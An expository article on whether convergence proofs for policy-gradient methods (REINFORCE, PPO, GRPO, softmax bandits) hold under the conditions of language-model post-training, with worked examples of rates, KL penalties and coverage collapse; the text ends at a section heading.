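# Do convergence proofs for policy gradients apply to language-model post-training?

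## Policy gradients, convergence and the conditions of post-training

Policy-gradient methods are reinforcement-learning algorithms that adjust a model's parameters so that outputs which earned more reward than average become more probable and the others less so. Developers of large language models use these methods in post-training, the stage that follows the model's initial training on predicting text. They sample the model's answers to mathematics problems, programming tasks or users' requests, score the answers, and update the model on the scores. Mathematicians have studied these methods for decades and have proved that some of them converge under stated conditions, meaning that repeated updates bring the model towards a definite end point. How far those proofs apply to post-training depends on how far their conditions hold there.

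When the reward in a training run stops rising, the model may have reached the best behaviour available to it, the learning signal may have died away, or the learning rate may be too large. The reward curve can look much the same in each case. With a convergence proof that covered the run, developers would know whether more training helps, roughly how much they need, and what it leads to. The last of these matters because a method that reliably maximises a correct reward will also reliably maximise a mistaken one. For now, developers settle most of this by experiment. *On the Optimization Dynamics of RLVR* (Suk and Duan, 2026) describes practitioners choosing critical settings by trial and error, where a bad choice can make training collapse. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) observes that even the recipes for leading open models show little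 consensus on which objective to optimise.

### From expected reward to a gradient

A prompt $x$ is the text the model receives, and a response $y$ is one complete output. The policy $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the model's probability distribution over responses to a prompt, where $\theta$ is all of the model's adjustable weights. A reward function $r(x,y)$ assigns each response a number. For tasks with checkable answers, that number usually comes from a verifier, a program that returns 1 for a correct response and 0 otherwise. The expected reward $J(\theta)$ is the average of $r(x,y)$ over the prompts in use and the responses drawn from the policy. With rewards of 0 and 1, the expected reward on a single prompt is the success rate on that prompt.

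A response is a sequence of tokens (words or fragments of words), and the policy's probability for the response is the product of its probabilities for each token given the tokens before it. Theorists can therefore treat each token as an action or the whole response as a single action. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, an online textbook, notes that many implementations treat the whole response as a single action. This makes the problem a contextual bandit, with one prompt, one action and one reward.

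To improve the policy, a developer needs the gradient of $J$, the direction in weight space along which expected reward rises fastest. For a single prompt it follows in two steps:

$$\nabla J(\theta)=\sum_y r(x,y)\,\nabla\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,r(x,y)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$$

$$=\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\,r(x,y)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\big].$$

In the first expression, the gradient applies only to the probabilities, because the reward of a given response does not depend on $\theta$. The second uses the chain rule, $\nabla\pi=\pi\,\nabla\log\pi$. The last line writes the sum as an average over responses drawn from the current policy. This result, the policy-gradient identity, requires that the reward not change when the weights change and that the samples come from the policy being updated.

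The identity matters because the exact gradient is a sum over every possible response, which nobody can compute. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{470}$ possible responses of only 100 tokens. The identity lets us estimate the gradient from a finite number of sampled responses and their observed rewards. REINFORCE, which Ronald Williams published in 1992, samples some responses, multiplies each one's $\nabla\log\pi_\theta$ by its reward, averages the results, and takes a step in that direction. In 1999 Sutton, McAllester and colleagues remarked in *Policy Gradient Methods for Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation* that REINFORCE learned much more slowly than methods with a learned value function and had received relatively little attention. REINFORCE is now the basis of the standard algorithms for post-training.

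The main weakness of REINFORCE is that its gradient estimates are noisy. If rewards are 0 or 1 and successes are rare, most samples contribute nothing and a few contribute a great deal. The usual remedy is to subtract a baseline $b(x)$ from every reward for the prompt. This doesn't change the average gradient, because $\sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,b(x)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=b(x)\,\nabla\sum_y\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$, which is zero since probabilities sum to one. If the baseline is the average reward, $r-b$ estimates the response's advantage, which is how much its reward exceeds the policy's average on that prompt. The update then pushes up the probability of sampled responses with above-average rewards and pushes down the probability of those with below-average rewards.

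### PPO, GRPO and the KL penalty

Generating responses is expensive, so developers prefer to take several gradient steps on each batch. After the first step, however, the policy no longer matches the one that produced the data. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) is an answer to this problem by Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*. For each token $a$ and preceding text $s$ it keeps track of a probability ratio between the current policy and the older one that produced the batch,

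$$\rho=\frac{\pi_\theta(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a\mid s)},\qquad\text{and maximises the average of}\quad \min\big(\rho A,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A\big),$$

where $A$ is the advantage and the clip function holds the ratio between $1-\varepsilon$ and $1+\varepsilon$. Take $\varepsilon=0.2$. A token with positive advantage stops contributing to the gradient once its probability stands 20% above its value at sampling time, and a token with negative advantage stops once its probability has fallen by 20%. If the ratio has moved the wrong way, the gradient stays on and pulls it back. Clipping therefore removes the incentive to go further but does not forbid it, because updates driven by other tokens can still carry the ratio past the edge.

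The original support for clipping was experimental. Schulman and colleagues called repeated steps on one batch under the plain objective "not well-justified" and compared the alternatives on seven simulated robotics tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. Without clipping or a penalty, the average was −0.39, though one task lowered it sharply. Clipping at 0.2 averaged 0.82, and the best penalty version averaged 0.74. Their policies were networks with two hidden layers of 64 units each, far smaller than a language model.

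PPO usually takes its advantages from a value function, which for language models is a second large network trained to predict future reward at every token. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which first appeared in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), does without it. GRPO samples a group of $G$ responses to the same prompt and uses the group's own average as the baseline:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

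Every token in response $i$ receives the same advantage $A_i$, and the clipped ratio works as in PPO. Suppose the policy answers one problem eight times and the verifier returns 1, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.433. Each correct response gets an advantage of $0.75/0.433\approx 1.73$ and each wrong one gets $-0.25/0.433\approx -0.58$, so the eight values sum to zero. If only one response were correct, it would get about 2.65 and the others −0.38. If all eight were right, or all eight wrong, every advantage would be zero. (Implementations such as the one in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Physics* (2026) add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.) The policy then learns nothing from that prompt, even though sampling the responses took compute. *Self-Distilled Reasoner* (2026) lists this among the main limitations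 of this style of training.

Dividing by the standard deviation changes what the algorithm optimizes. On a prompt with success rate $p$, the standard deviation of a 0-or-1 reward is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. The division therefore multiplies the gradient by 2 for a prompt that the policy solves half the time, and by about 10 for one that it solves 1% or 99% of the time. Suk and Duan's simplified one-step GRPO update also divides by the length of the response. With these weights, the update is no longer, in general, the gradient of average reward across prompts. A variant named Dr. GRPO drops the standard deviation, but Lambert points out that this gives less weight to prompts on which only one or two samples succeed, which may carry some of the most useful signal.

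Many recipes also include a KL penalty. It subtracts from the objective a multiple $\beta$ of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the trained policy and a reference policy, usually a frozen copy of the model from before reinforcement learning:

$$J_\beta(\theta)=J(\theta)-\beta\,\mathbb{E}\!\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right].$$

The divergence is zero when the two policies agree and grows as they differ more. The reference policy is distinct from the older policy in PPO's ratio, though the two are easy to confuse. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Physics*, the older policy samples the current batch, and the reference policy enters only through the penalty.

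A KL penalty also changes which policy is optimal. The penalised objective is maximised by a policy proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$, rather than by the policy with the highest reward. If the reference policy succeeds on a quarter of its attempts and $\beta$ is 0.5, the penalised optimum succeeds on about 71% of them, and even a perfect optimiser would go no higher. A smaller $\beta$ raises this limit and lets the policy move further from the reference. Lambert reports that such penalties have become less common as developers moved to verifiable rewards, and that many recipes for reasoning models omit them. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025), for example, omits the penalty and gives exploration as the reason.

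### Four meanings of convergence

The weakest guarantee in the literature is that the gradient tends to zero. Sutton and colleagues proved this for any differentiable policy, including neural networks. Their proof requires bounded rewards, bounded second derivatives of the policy, a value function of a matching form that the algorithm refits at every step, and step sizes that shrink to zero while their sum grows without limit. In *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods*, Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues (2019) use the term "folklore guarantee" for the general version, which says that the method reaches a stationary point if the objective is smooth enough and the gradients are exact or unbiased.

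A stationary point need not be a good policy. For a prompt with one right response and one wrong one, a softmax policy gives each response a probability proportional to the exponential of an adjustable score called a logit. The gradient of the success rate $p$ with respect to the right response's logit is $p(1-p)$. It is just under 0.001 both at $p=0.001$, where the policy almost always fails, and at $p=0.999$, where it almost always succeeds, so the size of the gradient doesn't distinguish the two policies. Suk and Duan make a related criticism of earlier convergence results for post-training, most of which bound the size of the gradient and so establish less than a statement about reward would.

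Global convergence means that expected reward approaches the highest value that any policy can reach. Agarwal and colleagues proved it for softmax policies with exact gradients and a separate parameter for every action in every state. A method limited to a restricted family of policies can do no better than the best policy in that family, which may be worse than the best policy overall.

Many global convergence results guarantee convergence eventually, without bounding how many updates it takes. *Rethinking the Global Convergence of Softmax Policy Gradient with Linear Function Approximation* (2025) proves that, for a class of bandit problems, any constant learning rate eventually leads to the optimal action. In the paper's experiments, expected reward oscillates or plateaus along the way. Even a plateau of a million updates would be consistent with the theorem, so a guarantee of this kind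 can leave the result of a finite run largely open.

Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, proved that with exact gradients the gap to the best reward shrinks at least as fast as some constant $C$ divided by the number of updates. The practical value of this bound depends on $C$, which varies with the problem and the starting policy. If $C$ is 10, the bound guarantees a gap of 0.1 or less after 100 updates, but if $C$ is ten million, that guarantee takes a hundred million updates. Saying only that a method "converges at rate $1/t$" leaves out $C$, so two theorems with the same rate can give very different guarantees for a run of a few thousand steps.

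*A Lyapunov Analysis of Softmax Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits* (Lattimore, 2026) defines regret for a learner that picks one action per round and sees a noisy reward. Regret over $n$ rounds is the sum of the differences between the best action's average reward and that of the action chosen. A learner that always picks an action that is worse by 0.1 has a regret of $0.1n$. A good learner's regret grows like the logarithm of $n$, so its average loss per round approaches zero. If the expected gap after $t$ updates is at most $C/t$, then the expected total over 10,000 rounds is at most about $9.8\,C$. The converse does not hold, because a small total still allows an occasional bad policy, possibly the last one. The total is what matters for a recommender system that learns while it serves customers. A developer who discards the training samples and releases one checkpoint cares more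 about the final policy, and for them regret mainly measures wasted computation.

The same algorithm can succeed in one of these senses and fail in another. Lattimore cites a proof that softmax policy gradient converges to the best action for any constant learning rate, if the best action is unique. His own logarithmic bound on regret requires a learning rate below a threshold that shrinks with the square of the smallest gap between the best action and any other.

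### Three things called non-stationarity

In reinforcement learning the model produces its own training data, so every update alters the next batch, whereas in ordinary supervised learning the dataset stays the same. This is the mildest form of what is called non-stationarity, and theory for on-policy training (training on samples from the current policy) already accounts for it. The policy-gradient identity averages over the current policy's responses, so a fresh batch gives an unbiased estimate of the current gradient. Sutton and colleagues proved the matching result for problems with many steps, where a change of policy also changes which situations the learner meets. They showed that the gradient contains no separate term for that effect. Expected reward is still one fixed function of the weights. An unbiased estimate can be poor, however, because a policy that almost never produces the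 best response gets almost no evidence about it.

Stale data violate the condition that samples come from the policy being updated. Lambert says that one to four gradient steps per batch are common, and every step after the first uses responses from an earlier version of the policy. The gap between the policy that generates responses and the one being updated can be wider in asynchronous systems, where one set of machines generates responses, possibly with older weights, while another trains. A gap can remain even with identical weights, because generation and training software may round numbers differently and so assign slightly different probabilities to the same token.

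Importance weighting corrects for such a mismatch in principle by multiplying each response's contribution by the ratio of its probability under the current policy to its probability under the policy that sampled it. This ratio is a product over tokens, so it can become extreme for a long response. If each of 1,000 tokens has become 1% more probable, the ratio is about 21,000, and that single response can outweigh the rest of the batch. PPO and GRPO instead use a separate ratio for each token and clip it, which limits extreme values but makes the correction inexact. According to Lambert, the ratios of rare but important tokens, such as key steps in an argument, easily leave the permitted range, and those tokens then receive no gradient.

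Theorems that guarantee convergence to an optimum also assume that the optimum stays fixed, but the objective changes if the reward or the mix of prompts changes during training. Developers may retrain a reward model, repair a verifier that accepted wrong answers, or add harder problems as the policy improves. If the change doesn't depend on the policy, each step still follows the gradient of the current objective, but steps before and after the change optimize different objectives. If the change does depend on the policy, as when developers retrain a reward model on the policy's latest outputs, the reward depends indirectly on the weights, and the policy gradient identity omits that dependence.

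Some algorithms change the objective deliberately. Huang and colleagues study methods that periodically replace the reference policy in the KL penalty with the latest version of the model, which gives each round of training a new penalised objective. Filtering has the less obvious effect of changing which prompts fill a batch as the policy learns. *Reasoning Curriculum* keeps only groups that contain at least one right and one wrong response, a filter taken from DAPO, a GRPO variant. With groups of eight, a prompt with a 50% success rate passes this filter 99% of the time, compared with about 34% of the time at a 95% success rate and about 8% at a 1% success rate. Since groups with identical rewards have zero advantage anyway, the filter by itself mostly changes the size of the average step and not its direction, whereas a curriculum that swaps one kind of problem for another changes both.

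### The classical assumptions and actual practice

The table compares the usual assumptions of the classical proofs with what developers typically do. Some theorems drop one or two of these assumptions, and certain training runs come closer to meeting some of them than the right-hand column suggests.

| Classical assumption | What it means | Usual practice in post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Exact gradient | Each update averages over every possible response | A handful of sampled responses per prompt; groups with identical rewards give no signal |
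| One logit per action | An update can set each response's score independently | Billions of shared weights; learning from one response shifts the probabilities of many others, on other prompts too |
| Fixed, correct reward | The same response always earns the same reward, and maximising it is the goal | Learned reward models and imperfect verifiers; developers may revise the reward or the prompts during a run |
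| Fresh data | Every gradient uses the current policy | Several steps per batch; responses from older weights or from different software |
| Plain gradient ascent | New weights equal old weights plus a learning rate times the gradient | Clipped ratios, normalised advantages, sometimes a KL penalty; schedules for the learning rate; optimisers such as Adam, which rescales each weight's step using past gradients |

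Theorists chose the conditions in the left-hand column knowing their limits. Mei and colleagues call the setting with a separate parameter for each action "clearly limiting", but defend it as a necessary first step and as the setting where the cleanest results have appeared. Sharing parameters lets a model apply what it learns from one problem to problems it has never seen, which is much of the point of post-training, but it also means that an update that helps the model with one prompt can worsen its responses to another.

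Some of the cleanest bounds also assume that the initial policy gives every action the same probability, which for a language model would mean emitting random strings of tokens. Post-training instead begins with a model that already answers a fair share of its prompts correctly, thanks to pretraining on which developers spend heavily. Huang and colleagues argue that most existing guarantees make no use of this advantage, because they either require the uniform start or cannot rule out poor performance from a good one.

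## Proofs that assume exact gradients

The 1999 theorem of Sutton and colleagues guarantees only that the gradient tends to zero, and its proof relies on four conditions. Bounded rewards limit how high expected reward can go. Bounded second derivatives limit how quickly the gradient can change, so a small enough step along it can't overshoot. Refitting a value function of matching form at every update makes the computed direction equal to the true gradient. The step sizes shrink towards zero, so they eventually become small enough not to overshoot, but their sum grows without limit, so training can't stall while the gradient is still large.

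For a single prompt, with one logit per response and rewards between 0 and 1, Mei and colleagues worked out how small is small enough. At a learning rate of 2/5, every exact-gradient update raises the expected reward $J$ by at least a fifth of the gradient's squared length:

$$J_{t+1}-J_t\;\ge\;\tfrac15\,\lVert\nabla J_t\rVert^2 .$$

Expected reward can't rise by more than 1 in total, so the squared gradient lengths can't add up to more than 5. At least one of the first 500 updates must therefore have a gradient of length at most 0.1. This guarantee gives a definite number of steps, but it concerns only the gradient.

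If $J$ were a concave function of the logits, reaching a stationary point would be enough, because every stationary point of a concave function is a global maximum. Mei and colleagues show that $J$ is not always concave, using an example with three responses. Halfway between two settings of the logits, expected reward is about 0.5917, while the average of its values at the two settings is about 0.5923. A concave function's value at the midpoint is never below that average. A proof of global convergence therefore has to use some property specific to softmax policies.

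### Reaching the best policy in the limit

Agarwal and colleagues supplied such a proof for tabular softmax policies, meaning policies with a separate logit for every action in every state. On a single prompt, the derivative of expected reward with respect to the logit $\theta_a$ of response $a$ is

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial\theta_a}=\pi(a)\,\big(r(a)-J\big).$$

A response's logit rises when its reward is above the current average and falls when it is below. The speed is proportional to the response's probability $\pi(a)$, so the logit of a rare response barely moves, even if its reward is high. This factor causes most of the difficulties below.

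With three responses A, B and C, whose rewards satisfy $r_A>r_B>r_C$, the argument for global convergence starts from the fact that expected reward $J$ never falls if the learning rate is small enough. Since $J$ is also bounded above, it converges to some value $J_\infty$. The gradient tends to zero, so $\pi(a)(r(a)-J)$ tends to zero for each response, and so does the probability of any response whose reward differs from $J_\infty$. The probabilities sum to one, so $J_\infty$ must equal one of the three rewards. It can't be $r_C$, because $J$ starts above $r_C$ and never falls.

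Suppose, then, that training settles on B. A's logit never falls, because A's reward is always above average. B's logit must nevertheless outgrow A's without limit, since B ends up with all the probability. The three derivatives always sum to zero, so the sum of the logits stays fixed, and C's logit must fall without limit. C therefore becomes negligible even in comparison with A. But

$$J-r_B=\pi(A)\,(r_A-r_B)-\pi(C)\,(r_B-r_C),$$

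and this becomes positive once C is rare enough relative to A. Expected reward is then above $r_B$ and can't come back down to it, which contradicts the supposition. Training must settle on A.

This argument doesn't limit how long any stage takes. The proof holds even if A becomes extremely rare before C becomes rarer still. Similarly, Agarwal and colleagues' theorem holds for any finite number of states and actions but gives no convergence rate.

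Their theorem also requires every state to have a positive probability of being the starting state in training. Mei and colleagues show what can go wrong otherwise, using a set of separate one-step problems, much like unrelated prompts. If training never visits one of these problems, the gradient for its logits is zero, and the policy there doesn't improve. In a language model, shared weights may improve the policy on an unvisited prompt, but the theorem doesn't cover shared weights.

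### The Łojasiewicz-type inequality and the 1/t rate

To get a rate, Mei and colleagues needed to rule out a small gradient far from the optimum. Inequalities that do this bear the name of the Polish mathematician Stanisław Łojasiewicz. Write $a^*$ for the best response, assume for now that there is only one, and let $\delta=r(a^*)-J$ be the gap between the best reward and the current average. The gradient is a list of derivatives, one per logit, and its length is at least the size of any single entry. Taking the entry for the best response gives

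$$\lVert\nabla J\rVert\;\ge\;\pi(a^*)\,\big(r(a^*)-J\big)=\pi(a^*)\,\delta .$$

When the policy is far from optimal, the gradient can be small only if the best response has low probability. From this point on, the analysis depends on that probability.

The rest takes three steps. The bound on improvement per update says that the gap shrinks by at least a fifth of the squared gradient length, so

$$\delta_{t+1}\;\le\;\delta_t-\tfrac15\,\pi_t(a^*)^2\,\delta_t^2 .$$

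Next, replace $\pi_t(a^*)$ by $c$, the lowest probability that the best response has at any point in training. Dividing by $\delta_t\delta_{t+1}$ then shows that $1/\delta$ grows by at least $c^2/5$ with every update. Since the gap starts at 1 or less, it follows that

$$\delta_t\;\le\;\frac{5}{c^2\,t}.$$

(The paper's main theorem omits the factor of 5, but the lemma behind it includes it.) The bound would guarantee nothing if $c$ were zero. Mei and colleagues rule this out using Agarwal and colleagues' result: the best response's probability tends to 1 and is never exactly zero, so its minimum along the way is positive. The rate thus depends on a theorem that gives no rate, and all the information about time missing from that theorem is now in $c$.

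If the initial policy gives all $K$ responses equal probability, $c$ is at least $1/K$, and the bound becomes $5K^2/t$. With three responses, it guarantees a gap of 0.01 after 4,500 updates. With the $10^{470}$ possible responses of 100 tokens, it guarantees the same gap after about $10^{943}$ updates. More generally, Mei and colleagues prove that the best response never loses probability if it starts at least as probable as every other response. On a real prompt, this condition would require the model's most likely response to be a best one already.

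The bound is worse when a prompt has several best responses, because the constant in the inequality becomes their total probability divided by the square root of their number. If a correct answer has a million acceptable wordings, each with its own logit, the bound is a million times larger than for a prompt with one correct wording and the same success rate.

A better proof could improve the constants, but not the overall form. Mei and colleagues prove that after enough updates the gap is at least $\Delta^2/(6t)$, where $\Delta$ is the difference between the best and second-best rewards, so no analysis can establish a rate faster than $1/t$ for this algorithm. They also show that any inequality of this type must include the best response's probability. In their example, the rewards are 5, 4 and 4, and the best response has probability 0.002. The gap is almost 1, but the gradient's length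 is only about 0.0024.

An entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for staying random, speeds up convergence. Mei and colleagues show that the distance to the optimum then shrinks exponentially, but the bonus also changes which policy is optimal. With a bonus of strength $\tau$, the optimal policy is proportional to $e^{r/\tau}$. For rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0 and $\tau=0.1$, it gives the best response a probability of only 73%. The rate depends on the lowest probability that any response, good or bad, has during training, and for a language model this is too small for the guarantee to be useful. Mei and colleagues also propose training with the bonus first and then switching it off, because the optimum with the bonus always ranks the best response highest, and from there its probability can only rise.

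### When reward rises and the best response becomes rarer

The best response's probability can go down even with exact gradients and a correct reward, which makes the constant $c$ more of a problem. For example, suppose a prompt has three responses, with the rewards and probabilities below. The average reward is $0.05\times1+0.60\times0.9+0.35\times0=0.59$. The last column gives the rate at which each probability changes, per unit of learning rate, for an infinitesimally small step.

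| Response | Reward | Probability | Derivative for its logit | Rate of change of its probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.05 | 0.0205 | −0.0010 |
| B | 0.9 | 0.60 | 0.1860 | +0.0874 |
| C | 0 | 0.35 | −0.2065 | −0.0864 |

A's logit rises at a rate of 0.0205 because A's reward is above average. B's reward is lower than A's, but B is twelve times as probable, so its logit rises nine times as fast. Under softmax, a response gains probability only if its logit rises faster than the probability-weighted average of all logit changes, which here is about 0.0404. A's logit rises more slowly than that, so A becomes less probable. Average reward still rises, at a rate of about 0.078, because probability moves from C to B.

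The probability of A, the best response, keeps falling for some time. For three responses, Mei and colleagues prove that it stops falling by the time its ratio to the probability of C, the worst response, reaches $(r_B-r_C)/(2(r_A-r_B))$. Here that threshold is 4.5, and training starts with A only one-seventh as probable as C. If we follow the gradient in small steps, A falls from 5% to about 1.1% while average reward climbs from 0.59 to about 0.90. The gradient's length drops from 0.28 to under 0.003, so the reward curve rises quickly and then flattens. At a learning rate of 2/5, average reward takes roughly 3,000 updates to reach 0.99. With $c=0.011$, the bound $5/(c^2t)$ guarantees this only after about four million updates, so the bound, though valid, is far too loose for planning.

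In one experiment, Mei and colleagues compare two nearly identical starting policies on a problem with three responses, whose rewards are 1, 0.9 and 0.1. Both policies give the worst response 94% of the probability. When the best response starts with 5% and the middle one with 1%, the policy is close to optimal after 100 updates. When those two probabilities are swapped, the policy takes more than 7,000 updates just to move away from the middle response. The speed of convergence depends on which of the two better responses is more likely when the probability of the worst one starts to fall.

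### Multi-step problems

Training involves a sequence of decisions if each token is an action or if the model works through many rounds of tool use. Theorists model such a sequence as a Markov decision process, in which an action in one state earns a reward and leads to another state. A discount factor $\gamma$ multiplies a reward $k$ steps away by $\gamma^k$, and the effective horizon, $1/(1-\gamma)$, is roughly the number of future steps that matter. Mei and colleagues' $1/t$ rate also holds in this setting, but the constant also contains the number of states and the sixth power of the effective horizon, which is about 244 million for a horizon of 25 steps.

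A large constant in an upper bound may just reflect a crude proof. Li, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge*, showed that some problems really are this slow, and slower. For any discount factor above 0.96 and any large enough number of states $|\mathcal S|$, they construct a problem on which tabular softmax policy gradient with learning rate $\alpha$ needs at least

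$$\frac{c_1}{\alpha}\,|\mathcal S|^{\,2^{\,c_2/(1-\gamma)}}$$

updates to bring the average gap down to 0.07, where rewards lie between −1 and 1 and $c_1$ and $c_2$ are fixed positive constants. The horizon sits in an exponent of an exponent. The algorithm has every advantage that the theory usually grants: exact gradients, an initial policy that gives all actions equal probability, and training that starts equally often from every state. No state has more than three actions. Poor exploration therefore can't explain the result.

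The difficulty comes from a chain of states in which learning at each state depends on learning at others. The first two main states each need at least about $|\mathcal S|/\alpha$ updates. Each later one needs at least about $t^{1.5}$ updates, where $t is the number needed by the state two places earlier. Ignoring constants, if the first state takes $10^4$ updates, the third takes at least $10^6$, the fifth $10^9$ and the ninth more than $10^{20}$.

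Agarwal and colleagues' theorem and Mei and colleagues' rate both still hold on this problem, but $c$ is extremely small. Li and colleagues designed the chain as a worst case, however, so we can't infer from it how often real multi-step tasks resemble it. If the whole response counts as a single action, the problem has only one step and Li and colleagues' theorem doesn't apply.

Li and colleagues contrast their result with Agarwal and colleagues' bound for the natural policy gradient, a variant that rescales the gradient according to how strongly each parameter affects the policy. That bound doesn't depend on the number of states and grows only with the square of the effective horizon. On a single prompt, a natural-gradient update multiplies each response's probability by $e^{\alpha r}$ and renormalises, so a response's rarity doesn't slow its proportional growth. In the three-response example,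 one such update with $\alpha=1$ raises A from 5% to about 6.9%. Li and colleagues, who count PPO among the methods based on natural gradients, suggest that this contrast helps explain its success in practice. PPO's connection to the theorem is loose, however, because PPO takes ordinary gradient steps on a clipped objective, which the theorem doesn't cover.

### Coverage collapse from a good start

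Li and colleagues' result needs a long horizon, and other known lower bounds for exact gradients need the best response to be rare from the beginning. Post-training seems to avoid both problems when it treats the response as one action and starts from a capable model. Huang and colleagues proved that it can be exponentially slow anyway. They measure the quality of a policy's starting point by its response coverage,

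$$\mathcal C_\pi=\mathbb E_x\!\left[\frac{1}{\pi(\text{a best response}\mid x)}\right],$$

which is the number of samples needed, on average, to see a best response. Smaller values are better.

Their Theorem 2.1 concerns REINFORCE with exact gradients and a tabular softmax policy. For any target gap $\varepsilon$ up to 1/64, there is a single-prompt problem where the starting policy has coverage of at most 6 but needs a number of updates exponential in $1/\sqrt\varepsilon$ before it stays within $\varepsilon$ of the best reward. (This $\varepsilon$ is not PPO's clipping range.) At some point before then, the policy's coverage also becomes exponentially bad, which Huang and colleagues call coverage collapse. The theorem holds for every learning rate up to 1/5 and for a KL penalty of any strength, including none.

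The problem they construct is a sharper version of the three-response example. Response A earns 1 and starts with probability 1/6. Response B earns $1-3\varepsilon$ and starts at 1/3. The remaining half of the probability is spread evenly over about $1/\varepsilon$ responses that earn 0. Each of these is so rare that its logit barely moves, so the policy reduces the group's probability mainly by raising B's logit, and A's more slowly. Average reward rises at every update of this phase, while A's probability falls to the order of $e^{-1/(4\sqrt\varepsilon)}$. In the second phase, A has to overtake B, because average reward stays more than $\varepsilon$ below the maximum for as long as B is more probable. A's only advantage is that it earns $3\varepsilon$ more than B, and the derivative for A's logit multiplies that difference by A's tiny probability.

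Huang and colleagues contrast this with sampling from the starting model and keeping the response with the highest reward. In their problem, 26 samples include a best response with probability above 99%. The starting model therefore already gives the best responses enough probability to be found by sampling, but the optimisation temporarily takes that probability away.

How much this matters depends heavily on $\varepsilon$. With the constants from the full proof and the largest permitted learning rate, the theorem gives the following minimum numbers of updates.

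| Target gap $\varepsilon$ | Minimum with a KL penalty of any strength | Minimum without a penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 | 17 |
| 0.001 | about 680 | about $4\times10^{25}$ |
| 0.0001 | about $6\times10^{10}$ | about $10^{270}$ |

At a target gap of one percentage point, the theorem guarantees almost nothing. The guarantee becomes strong only at much finer accuracy, where the exponential wait in the theorem's construction is for a very small amount of extra reward. At $\varepsilon=0.0001$, for example, settling on B already earns 0.9997.

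Actual runs can be much slower than these minimums. Huang and colleagues tested a modified problem in which B earns 0.8, A starts at 1/16 and there are 100 worthless responses. With exact gradients, a learning rate of 1 and a KL penalty to the starting model, REINFORCE first reached a reward of 0.99 at update 7,364, after a long plateau. They chose these values to make the collapse easy to see, so the run illustrates the mechanism but isn't evidence of how common it is. They expect the collapse to persist in more complicated settings with sampling noise, but they haven't proved it.

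The construction also relies on graded rewards. If a verifier returns only 0 or 1, every response on every prompt has its own logit, and there is no penalty, then the expected reward on each prompt equals the probability of a best response, so one can't rise while the other falls. Reward models and partial credit remove this guarantee because a response can score almost as well as the best one. Shared weights can remove it too, even with a perfect verifier. If the success rates on two prompts go from 50% and 50% to 99% and 5%, average reward rises from 0.50 to 0.52, but coverage worsens from 2 to about 10.5.

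### Why the KL penalty does not prevent it

The starting model has good coverage, so a strong enough penalty for moving away from it protects that coverage. But a penalty that strong also keeps the policy from reaching the target.

In Huang and colleagues' problem, A starts half as probable as B. The optimum under a penalty of strength $\beta$ reweights the starting policy by $e^{r/\beta}$, so there the odds of A against B are $\tfrac12 e^{3\varepsilon/\beta}$. Coming within $\varepsilon$ of the best reward requires A to have a probability of at least 2/3, which leaves at most 1/3 for B and makes the odds at least 2. The exponential must therefore be at least 4, which gives

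$$\beta\;\le\;\frac{3\varepsilon}{\ln 4}\approx 2.2\,\varepsilon .$$

For a target gap of 0.01, $\beta$ can be no more than about 0.022.

A penalty of order $\varepsilon$ is too weak to counter the collapse, because the policy is moving towards B in response to a much larger difference in reward: B earns almost 1 and the worthless responses earn 0. The penalty does begin to favour A as A becomes rarer, but the extra reward it gives A grows only with the logarithm of A's rarity. If A becomes 100 times rarer relative to the starting model, the penalty adds $\beta\ln 100$ to A's effective reward, or about 0.1 when $\beta$ is 0.022. The gradient multiplies that extra reward by A's probability, which has fallen by a factor of 100.

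This analysis applies only when the penalty is always measured relative to the starting model. Huang and colleagues' remedy is to reset the reference policy during training.

### From a limit to a number of updates

For a tabular softmax policy with exact gradients and a fixed reward, the proofs establish where training ends up, but a developer can't use them to work out how many updates are needed. The bound $5/(c^2t)$ depends on $c$, the lowest probability that the best response has at any point in the run, which nobody knows until the run is over. A developer can easily estimate the probability at the start by sampling, but Huang and colleagues' problem shows that this estimate can be a very poor guide to $c$.

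On a single prompt with 0-or-1 rewards and no penalty, the difficulty disappears, because the success rate never falls and $c$ is its initial value. For a model that starts with a 25% success rate, the bound guarantees a 99% success rate after 8,000 updates if exactly one response is correct, but only after eight billion if a million differently worded responses are correct. The numbers differ because every response has its own logit, so nothing learned about one carries over to another. In a language model, shared weights can change the probabilities of many responses at once, so a count from the tabular setting may be too high or too low.

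## Proofs that allow sampled actions and rewards

In practice, a policy-gradient update uses only a few sampled responses, so chance affects every step. An unlucky batch can make the best response less probable, which makes it less likely to appear in the next batch. A convergence proof for sampled gradients has to show that training recovers from such batches.

Most of these proofs concern a bandit with $K$ actions, each with its own logit. In every round the policy samples one action $a$, observes a reward $R$, which may be noisy, and updates the logit of every action $b$ by

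$$\theta_b\;\leftarrow\;\theta_b+\eta\,\big(\mathbf 1[b=a]-\pi(b)\big)\,R ,$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\mathbf 1[b=a]$ is 1 for the sampled action and 0 for the others. This is REINFORCE with one sample and no baseline. For a language model with a single prompt, each action is a complete response.

### Convergence to a stationary point

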